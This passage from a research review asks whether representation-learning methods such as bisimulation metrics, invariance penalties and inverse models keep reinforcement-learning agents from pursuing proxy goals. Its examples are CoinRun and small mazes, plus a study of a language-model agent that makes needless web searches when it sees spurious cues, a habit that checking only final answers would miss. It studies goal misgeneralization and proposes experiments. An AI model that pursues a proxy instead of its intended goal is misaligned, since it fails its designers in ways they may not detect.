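The merger does limited harm here, since the agent should step left for both coins. An agent that tried going left would find that this earns reward, even with merged features. The merger would do more harm in a room where the agent can also move up and down. If the policy is still "go right" and the coin is directly above or directly below the agent, the agent earns no reward in either case, so the distance is again 0. But the agent should step up in one case and down in the other. An encoder that reproduced this distance would hide the information the agent needs to stop following the proxy.

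Random actions help a little. If the corridor policy steps left 10% of the time, the distance between the coins in cells 2 and 3 rises from 0 to between 0.1 and 0.2. That is still small compared with 1.9, so noisy training could easily erase the difference.

The right policy can also cause problems. If the agent starts in cell 3 and always goes to the coin, it earns 0 on the first step and 1 on the second, whether the coin is in cell 1 or cell 5. The distance between these two states is therefore 0, although they require opposite actions. Agarwal and colleagues describe comparing rewards as "too permissive" when policies differ but rewards do not. An encoder that minimized this loss would discard which side the coin is on. If the policy then always went right, it would earn nothing with the coin in cell 1 and 0.9 with the coin in cell 5, so the distance would become 0.9 and the loss would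 separate the two states' features again.

A full agent is partly protected against this because its value loss also trains the encoder. From cell 3, the best return after a step to the right is 0.9 if the coin is in cell 5 but 0.73 if it is in cell 1. Accurate value estimates therefore require the encoder to distinguish the two coin positions, regardless of the metric loss.

Kemertas and Jepson (2022), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics*, analyse a procedure that repeatedly estimates the metric for the current policy, groups similar states, evaluates the policy on those groups and then improves it, so the metric and the policy keep changing together. They don't assume that the policy improves every time, and allow it to oscillate, but they still prove bounds on how far its long-run performance can fall short of the best. They also bound how much a small change in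 the policy can change the metric, and use this to argue for cautious policy updates.

Re-estimating the metric as the policy changes is a good reply to the worry that a metric learned under a bad policy is permanent, but only for the situations the agent trains on. In the original training corridor, "go right" is already optimal, so there is no reason for the policy to change, and re-estimating the metric gives the same result every time.

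The policy similarity metric, which compares optimal actions instead of rewards, avoids both problems. It separates a coin in cell 1 from a coin in cell 5, since the best first steps differ. It also merges the two states that exact bisimulation separated because of the wall, since the best plan in both is three steps to the left and never touches the wall. The policy-dependent metric would merge these two states as well, but only under a policy that already goes to the coin. However, the policy similarity metric requires someone to supply optimal policies for levels where the coin has moved, because on the original training levels the optimal action is always "right", which doesn't show that the coin matters.

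### Causes of the reward

Tracing the causes of the reward gives nearly the same result as exact bisimulation. In the corridor, the reward depends on the agent's cell, the coin's cell and the action. The agent's next cell depends on its current cell, the action and the position of the walls. The coin and the walls are therefore ancestors of the reward, but the poster is not.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem about ancestors allows environments to differ only in variables that are not ancestors. It covers a new poster or new wallpaper, but not a test in which someone moves the coin, which is the test that would show whether the agent had learned the right goal.

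*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts information by whether the agent can control it and whether it matters for reward. In the paper's example, a person opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain is controllable and relevant. A bird that flies off when the curtain moves is controllable but irrelevant, the weather is relevant but uncontrollable, and a distant plane is neither. The method tries to keep only the curtain. It can ignore the weather because opening the curtain is the best plan in any weather.

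Uncontrollable information is not always safe to drop, and they give traffic lights as an example. Their method may discard an uncontrollable factor only if it doesn't influence the controllable part and its effect on reward is a separate amount added to the rest. The coin fails the second condition even if the agent can't move it, because being in cell 2 earns a reward only when the coin is there too. The method therefore keeps the coin, and it keeps the wall because the wall limits the agent's movement. *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* uses a similar four-way sorting but concludes that all the factors relevant to reward matter for learning a policy, including those the agent can't control, so its method also keeps both the coin and the wall.

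### Inverse models may keep the wall and drop the coin

A multistep inverse model learns from actions without using reward. According to *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, the state it should recover contains whatever the agent can control and whatever affects that control, such as an obstacle in the way of a robot arm. By that definition, the state includes the wall but not the poster.

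Whether the coin belongs in the representation depends on what happens when the agent touches it. In the corridor, reaching the coin ends the episode. If the coin is in cell 4 and the agent is back in cell 3 two steps after leaving it, the agent must have gone left first, because going right would have ended the episode. The coin's position therefore helps predict the first action, so training favors an encoder that keeps it. If the coin instead vanished when touched, the agent could also affect the coin itself.

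But if the "coin" is a mark painted on the floor that gives a reward each time the agent enters its cell and has no other effect, an inverse model's encoder discards it, as it does the poster. The recovered state is guaranteed to be enough for optimal behaviour only if the reward does not depend on anything the encoder discards, and here the reward depends on the mark.

In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that an encoder can predict actions as well as possible and still merge states that require different actions. In their counterexample, planning with the merged states achieved half of the best return. They also prove that requiring the features to predict the immediate reward doesn't fix this. In the painted-mark example, the agent receives no reward at cell 3 whether the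 mark is in cell 1 or cell 5, so features that predict its immediate reward need not include the mark's position.

They tested this in a simple game in which the agent moves a paddle left and right to catch falling fruit, which it cannot control. They first trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, then froze them and trained agents on the resulting features. Agents using features from an inverse model learned more slowly and reached lower returns, and a second network could not accurately recover the fruit's position from those features. Adding randomly placed coloured circles to the background increased the disadvantage.

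For goal misgeneralization, keeping the wall but dropping the painted mark is worse than keeping both. If a frozen encoder does this, the policy can represent "go right" but not "go to the mark". Training the encoder on reward at the same time could bring the mark back, but only if the mark is useful in the training levels.

*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) proposes action-bisimulation, which keeps the recursive form of bisimulation but compares the immediate effects of actions instead of rewards. Two states are equivalent if the agent's actions have matching immediate effects in both and lead to equivalent states. The agent learns from reward only after the representation is finished, so the features can be reused across tasks. However, like an ordinary inverse model, the representation may discard a painted goal that doesn't affect movement.

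### The methods side by side

The table assumes that the positions of the coin, the poster and the wall vary independently in the training data. Augmentation is the exception, because it can produce new images of the poster by itself.

| Method | Decorative proxy (poster) | Movement-relevant proxy (wall) | Goal marker (coin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bisimulation | Drops it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
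| Policy-dependent metric | Drops it if the policy ignores it | May drop it if the policy's rewards don't depend on it | May drop it if the policy's rewards don't depend on it |
| Policy similarity metric | Drops it | Drops it if it never changes the best actions | Keeps it if it changes the best actions |
| Reward ancestors | Drops it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Multistep inverse model | Drops it if the policy that collected the data ignored it | Keeps it | Drops it unless it affects movement or the agent can change it |
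| Data augmentation | Drops it if someone chooses to alter it | Keeps it | Keeps it unless the alteration hides it |

The entries describe ideal versions of the methods. Luo and colleagues found that the trained encoders often fall well short of these ideals, even when they only have to remove noise.

### When the reward is itself a proxy

The reward determines everything that bisimulation keeps. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this in 2026 by training Deep Bisimulation for Control in a two-dimensional maze with two rewards. The first increased as the agent approached a fixed goal, so it depended on both the x and y coordinates. The second depended only on how far the agent's x coordinate was from a target value. With the second reward, the learned features became much less sensitive to y.

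The theory predicts this result, since a bisimulation can ignore y to the extent that y has no effect on present or future reward. In a maze, y probably still has some effect, because the walls that block movement along x vary with y. The test used a single small environment. The method's encoder also trains on value and reward predictions, which would themselves favour x, so the result is better evidence about the method as a whole than about the metric loss alone.

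Losing y is harmless if the reward matches what the designer wants. But suppose the designer wants the agent to reach the point (10, 10) and rewards it only for bringing x close to 10. An encoder that drops y gives (10, 0) and (10, 10) the same features. If the designer later corrects the reward to measure closeness to (10, 10), the first point should earn −10 and the second 0. A reward predictor that uses the old features has to predict the same number for both, and if the two points are equally common, the best prediction is −5. The designer therefore has to retrain the encoder as well as correct the reward.

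A mistaken reward can also reverse the roles of goal and proxy in the corridor. Suppose a designer wants the agent to fetch the coin but rewards it for entering cell 5, because the coin has always been there. Moving the coin changes neither reward nor movement, so exact bisimulation discards the coin and keeps the wall, even if the training data cover every coin position. Varied levels otherwise separate the two goals, but they can't help while the reward is wrong.

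Defenders of bisimulation can reply that it is meant to discard information the present task doesn't need. A relation that separates every pair of states is trivially a bisimulation, as Freed and colleagues note, but it simplifies nothing. The useful bisimulation is the coarsest, which keeps exactly the information needed to predict reward and make decisions. An encoder that also kept whatever might matter under some other reward would have to keep a great deal, much of it distracting for the present task.

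This reply is convincing when the reward is correct and won't change. It also allows for some changes, because an encoder trained on the reward that uses both x and y has what it needs for the reward that uses only x, though the reverse isn't true. Bastankhah and colleagues accept that bisimulation suits a known reward, and object mainly to using it for general pretraining, when the later task is still unknown.

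Their alternative, empowerment, keeps everything relevant to control under the conditions they assume, so its features would suit any reward that depends only on that information. In the maze, it keeps both coordinates but not a mark painted on the corridor floor, because the agent can't change the mark and the mark doesn't affect the agent's movement.

Rakelly and colleagues prove that features that predict the next features as well as possible, given the action, are sufficient for every reward function. Such features have to include everything predictable, so they would also keep the ducks on the pond. They conjecture that no smaller representation would suffice for every reward. If they are right, a designer who expects to revise the reward has to either accept predictable distractions or be ready to retrain the encoder on the original images.

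## Do invariant representations stop agents pursuing proxy goals?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. A literature search found no experiment that trained agents with a bisimulation loss, an invariance penalty or a multistep inverse model and then checked which goal they pursued on levels where the intended goal and a proxy differ.

Some papers come close to testing this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested their revised bisimulation metric on simulated bodies and robot arms, but measured only how well agents learned a fixed task. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) used CoinRun. Its agents trained on 500 levels and then played harder ones, and its model of the game captured new enemies that competing methods missed. But the coin stayed in its usual place at the far right, so an agent that had learned only to reach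 the end of the level could have scored just as well.

### Why a smaller generalization gap doesn't settle it

Suppose a CoinRun agent gets the coin in 95% of training levels and 75% of unseen ones, while a second agent, trained with a new representation loss, gets it in 95% of both. The second agent copes better with unfamiliar enemies and platforms. But the coin is at the end of all these levels, so both agents may just be running to the end, which the second does more reliably in unseen levels.

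Moving the coin helps test whether agents pursue it, but the return on those levels can still be misleading. In the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, the standard agent had a 59.1% success rate with relocated coins, only slightly above the 55.5% of a policy that chose at random among three rightward moves. An agent can therefore achieve most of that score without pursuing coins, and the standard agent's small advantage probably comes from avoiding monsters and pits.

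### An invariance penalty on learned rewards

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) comes closest to directly testing an invariance penalty, but applies it to a reward function instead of a policy. The paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from expert behaviour. Experts with the same destination may prefer different routes. If a learner pools their demonstrations, the inferred reward can favour the most common route for its own sake, and an agent trained on that reward would then pursue a proxy.

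The researchers treated each group of experts as an environment and added the gradient penalty from invariant risk minimization. In the simplest version, a group's penalty is the squared difference between the average features along its paths and the average features along the paths that the inferred reward favours. Suppose one group follows the top edge of a grid, another follows the bottom edge, and both finish in the same corner. The feature "is on the top edge" has a different average for each group, so the favoured paths can't match both, and at least one group incurs a penalty. The feature "finishes in the corner" has the same average for both groups, so the favoured paths can match both.

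On a small grid with three routes and very unequal numbers of demonstrations, pooled training partly failed to recover a meaningful reward, while training with the penalty produced a reward that accounted for all three routes. The researchers then inferred rewards for five simulated robots, changed the robots' physics, and trained new policies on the inferred rewards. Across a wide range of changes in body mass, the penalty improved the true return for three robots and did not reduce it for the other two.

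This is encouraging, but the researchers reported the best-performing penalty weights for each robot, and similar selection made invariance penalties look better than they were on images. Altered physics also tests only whether an inferred reward can still teach a robot to run. A robot that scores badly may have learned a poor gait or pursued a different goal, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

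### Concept extrapolation

The 2023 paper also changed which goal a CoinRun agent pursued, without giving it any reward on the new levels. Its method, concept extrapolation, accepts that several reward functions fit the training data and looks for two that disagree elsewhere:

1. An agent trains as usual, with the coin always at the far right. This provides examples of situations that did and did not earn a reward.
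2. It explores 50 levels with relocated coins, moving mainly right, and stores images from the first 50 steps of each. It receives no reward there.
3. The algorithm compares the new images with the old ones and produces two candidate reward functions. In this case, one rewarded reaching the end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
4. A person looks at an example image for each candidate and picks the right one.
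5. The agent trains for 100,000 more steps on relocated-coin levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

The researchers then tested the agents on 50,000 other levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Concept extrapolation, average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Concept extrapolation, candidate chosen by a person | 71.7% |

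In one level, the standard agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall after passing the coin, while the new agent went back for it.

The method used two kinds of information that ordinary training lacked. The first came from unlabelled levels where the coin and the end of the level were in different places, which more of the original levels could not have provided. The second was a single bit from a person, who chose between two candidates. The two seem to have contributed about equally, since the agent gained 6.3 percentage points over the standard agent without the person's choice and another 6.3 with it.

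The paper's subtitle claims that it solves goal misgeneralization, but the agent still missed 28% of the coins. The algorithm is proprietary, and some of the authors work for the company that owns it. No comparison agent received the same extra training on the new levels with the end of the level as its reward, so the extra training alone may account for part of the gain. It is harder for extra training alone to explain why the agent returned to a coin it had passed.

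Concept extrapolation keeps both candidate features until new evidence or a person can settle which is right, whereas an invariance penalty is meant to select the right one automatically. But a person can only choose the coin if one of the candidates depends on it.

### Features that may not include the coin

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a standard CoinRun agent's features do not encode the coin. They let a PPO agent trained on the usual levels hand control to an expert, a second agent trained on levels where the coin had been moved. Ideally, the first agent would ask for help as soon as it saw a coin in an unusual place.

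When uncertainty about the next action triggered requests for help, most came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. An anomaly detector run on the agent's last layer of features did about as well as asking for help at random moments, and its requests showed no connection with the coin's appearance.

They then trained a separate policy on the test levels to decide when to request help. Given the raw image, this policy requested help in 11.4% of steps with the coin present and in none without it. Given only the first agent's features, it requested help in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges.

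Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features don't represent the coin at all. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Many of the coins were on ledges, so asking for help near ledges worked well whether or not the features represented the coin. The researchers also looked only at the last hidden layer. Training a network to predict the coin's position from each layer would test the conclusion more directly.

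If the representation omits the coin, a loss that only removes information can't restore it. A self-prediction loss is more likely to, because the coin moves across the screen as the agent walks and so helps to predict the next view. Even then, the agent would need a reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level.

### Proxies created by the agent's own habits

CoinRun's designers created a misleading correlation by putting the coin next to the wall, but an agent can also create one itself. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding and demonstrates it in a small maze.

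The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, walks to the other end, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal of that colour or −1 for reaching the other. It loses 0.1 with each step. At first, the agent has to remember the signal. But if it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, its position shows which signal it saw, and it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

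One experiment tested this by adding ice that made the agent slip from one path to the other. PPO agents did well in the original maze, but in the icy one their return rose and then fell as they settled into their usual paths. The ice led them only along routes that were also possible in training. The maze never linked position to colour, so the link came entirely from the agents' behaviour.

The representation methods have this problem too. Suau and colleagues define a representation that predicts rewards and its own next values, which they note is analogous to bisimulation. They prove that if the conditions need to hold only for states the current policy visits, the representation can leave out a variable that is necessary elsewhere and can also include one that is never necessary. A policy-dependent bisimulation loss trained on the agent's own recent data has the same limitation, because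 the data never contain an agent on the upper path that saw purple.

An invariance penalty would probably miss this proxy as well. Suppose the agent trains in several mazes with different wallpaper and forms the same habit in each. Position then predicts the correct goal equally well in all of them, so comparing the mazes doesn't expose the proxy.

More varied behaviour helps. DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, did well in the icy maze when it kept its last 100,000 steps but got worse when it kept only 10,000. Taking 10% of its actions at random fixed this. PPO stopped deteriorating when random actions replaced 20% of its own. In another task, where an agent must collect a key before opening a door, added noise wasn't enough.

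### How the advantage function weakens a habit

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) uses the key-and-door task to show that a standard component of reinforcement learning partly counteracts such habits. The agent starts near the key, so it almost always has the key by the time it reaches the last cell before the door. It can therefore learn a policy that depends only on its position and goes right in the last cell. This policy fails in a test where the agent starts in that cell without the key.

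The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the average return for the situation as the agent represents it. If φ leaves out the key, that average mixes cases with and without it. Suau proves that

advantage of a in s = (1 − P(s, a | φ(s))) · (Q(s, a) − average Q of the other cases)

P(s, a | φ(s)) is the share of experiences with the same features that involve this state and action. The first factor is smaller for more common state-action pairs, so their advantage shrinks, while the advantage of rare pairs stays large. The table gives Suau's figures for stepping right in the last cell when the agent's features contain only its position.

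| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance of having the key there | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The expected return of this step is 1 with the key and 0 without it. If training used these returns directly, each success would strengthen "go right" and a failure would have no effect. With advantages, a success has almost no effect for the more practised agent, while a failure strongly discourages the step. This pushes the network to take the key into account.

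In three small grid worlds, agents trained on advantages performed much better than agents trained on expected returns when they were off their usual paths. However, most PPO implementations rescale the advantages within each batch of data, which removes the effect. PPO agents with this rescaling failed the test. This probably explains why PPO did badly in the 2023 experiments even though it used advantages.

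Suau doesn't claim a guarantee, and the formula shows why none is possible. The advantage magnifies rare experiences, but only if they occur during training, and standard CoinRun training always places the coin at the end of the level.

### Goals that the network itself favours

When several goals fit the training levels, the one an agent pursues depends on its network and training history. Brown and Young studied this by training agents to reach a single object in small random mazes. The 12 possible objects combined three colours with four shapes. One agent trained on each object, and 96 others were copies of these agents that continued training on a second object.

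They tested these 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of objects made from four colours and six shapes. Some colours and shapes were new to the agents. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

The agents' choices were largely consistent, even though they had never before had to choose between two rewarding objects. For each agent, every object was given a single score, fitted to three quarters of the pairs. These scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. That figure covers a larger set of about 298 agents and excludes near-ties.

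Shape usually outweighed colour, although the reward did not favour either. Brown and Young fitted a model in which training on one object also raises the value of others that the network treats as similar. The fitted model implies that an agent with no prior preferences that trains on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63% of the red cross's value, but a red ring only 25%. After training on a red diamond, the figures are 42% for a blue diamond and 47% for a red ring. This network picks up crosses much more easily than diamonds, so the same reward rule produces an agent that seeks crosses in one case and leans towards red objects in the other.

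A representation loss would change these tendencies in the same way whichever goal the designer wanted. For instance, augmentation that recolours the images should make colour less influential, which helps if the designer wanted the agent to pursue crosses but hurts if the designer wanted it to pursue red objects. A loss that makes an agent pursue the coin more often in CoinRun might therefore do so only because it favours objects over positions.

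Earlier goals also persisted through later training. A version of the model that used only the last training object had a prediction error of 0.204, compared with 0.151 for the full model and 0.368 for random guessing. When both training objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second object. For example, an agent that already values red because of a red cross learns less about rings from a red ring.

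If the same holds for proxies, a representation loss added late in training may have less effect than one present from the start. But the order of the two objects mattered only slightly, since a model that ignored order had an error of 0.153. All the agents used PPO and the same type of convolutional network, with one training run each. Networks of this type are known to favour shape, so other networks may have different preferences.

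### Needless searches by language-model agents

A similar effect occurs in agents built on language models. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and earned a reward for each correct final answer. Every factual question contained an irrelevant cue, such as a tag that looked like the label of a web index. The researchers then tested whether adding the cue to a maths problem made the model search the web.

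The web-index tag raised the rate of searches from 0.9% to 40.1% on a set of school-level problems, and by 19.9 percentage points on harder problems. The agent could often ignore the search results and still answer correctly, so checking only its final answers would have missed much of this behavior.

Adding cues that looked like computer code to the maths problems in training produced no comparable increase in needless Python use. The researchers suggest that a cue influences the agent only when the agent has learned to use the associated tool well. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths barely changed.

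That fits goal misgeneralization, which also requires competence. But the comparison involves only two tools, and the cue's meaning also mattered. Adding the code-like cues to factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search well.

Counterexamples in the training data also weakened the effect. When the cue was an instruction on formatting the answer, the increase on hard maths problems was 21.7 points if every cued question in training was a search question and 11.7 points if 80% were. The increase disappeared at 70%. This agent needed many more counterexamples than the CoinRun agents, which improved markedly when the coin moved in only 2% of levels. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

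To address this, the researchers supervised the decision to use a tool. Another language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for every unnecessary one. Necessary calls earned nothing extra. With this penalty, the cues raised the search rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. The penalty probably works because the agent could answer some of the cued factual questions without searching, so it lost points if it searched whenever the cue appeared.

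The remedy depends on a judge that can tell when a search is necessary, and that is information about the intended behaviour, not a property of the agent's features. The remedy's results also cover only maths problems, where an agent that had stopped searching altogether would look just as successful.

### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive experiment would vary the share of levels that distinguish the goal from its proxy, as Langosco and colleagues and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* did, and compare representation losses at, say, six shares between 0 and 10%. At each share, some agents would use pooled training alone, and others would add a bisimulation loss, an invariance penalty, a multistep inverse model or a self-prediction loss. Self-prediction belongs in the comparison because it accounts for much of the filtering that researchers had credited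 to bisimulation.

Every method would have to share the same network, levels and number of training steps, as well as details such as feature normalization and advantage rescaling, since Suau's results show that rescaling advantages can change whether an agent relies on a proxy. Agents that play the same levels still collect different data, so a second version of the comparison should train all the encoders on one shared set of recordings, freeze them, and then train a policy on each encoder.

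The researchers should test the invariance penalty both with labels that mark the distinguishing levels and with levels grouped at random. The first test measures what the penalty can do with ideal labels, and the second uses information closer to what a designer would have. For every method, the researchers should choose settings without looking at the distinguishing test levels.

Experiments could separate what an agent pursues from how competent it is by recording three outcomes on each test level, as Brown and Young did: the agent reaches the goal first, the proxy first, or neither. Suppose two agents each reach the coin (the goal) first in 20% of levels, but the first agent reaches the end (the proxy) first in 70% and the second in 20%. Of the levels where an agent reaches either one, the first agent reaches the coin first in only 22%, compared with 50% for the second. The second agent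 is also much less competent, since it reaches neither in 60% of levels, compared with 10% for the first.

Swapping the goal and the proxy would be the most informative addition. Half of the agents would earn reward for getting the coin and half for reaching the end of the level. Testing six methods (counting both versions of the invariance penalty) with six shares and two rewards, at ten runs per combination, would take 720 runs. In small mazes, at about 80 minutes per run, that is about 960 hours on one graphics processor.

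When no training level is distinguishing, agents in both halves receive exactly the same rewards, so a method that makes them seek the coin in one half must also do so in the other. It will therefore score very well in one half and very badly in the other. As the share of distinguishing levels rises, the rewards start to differ, and a method that makes better use of this evidence should need fewer such levels in both halves.
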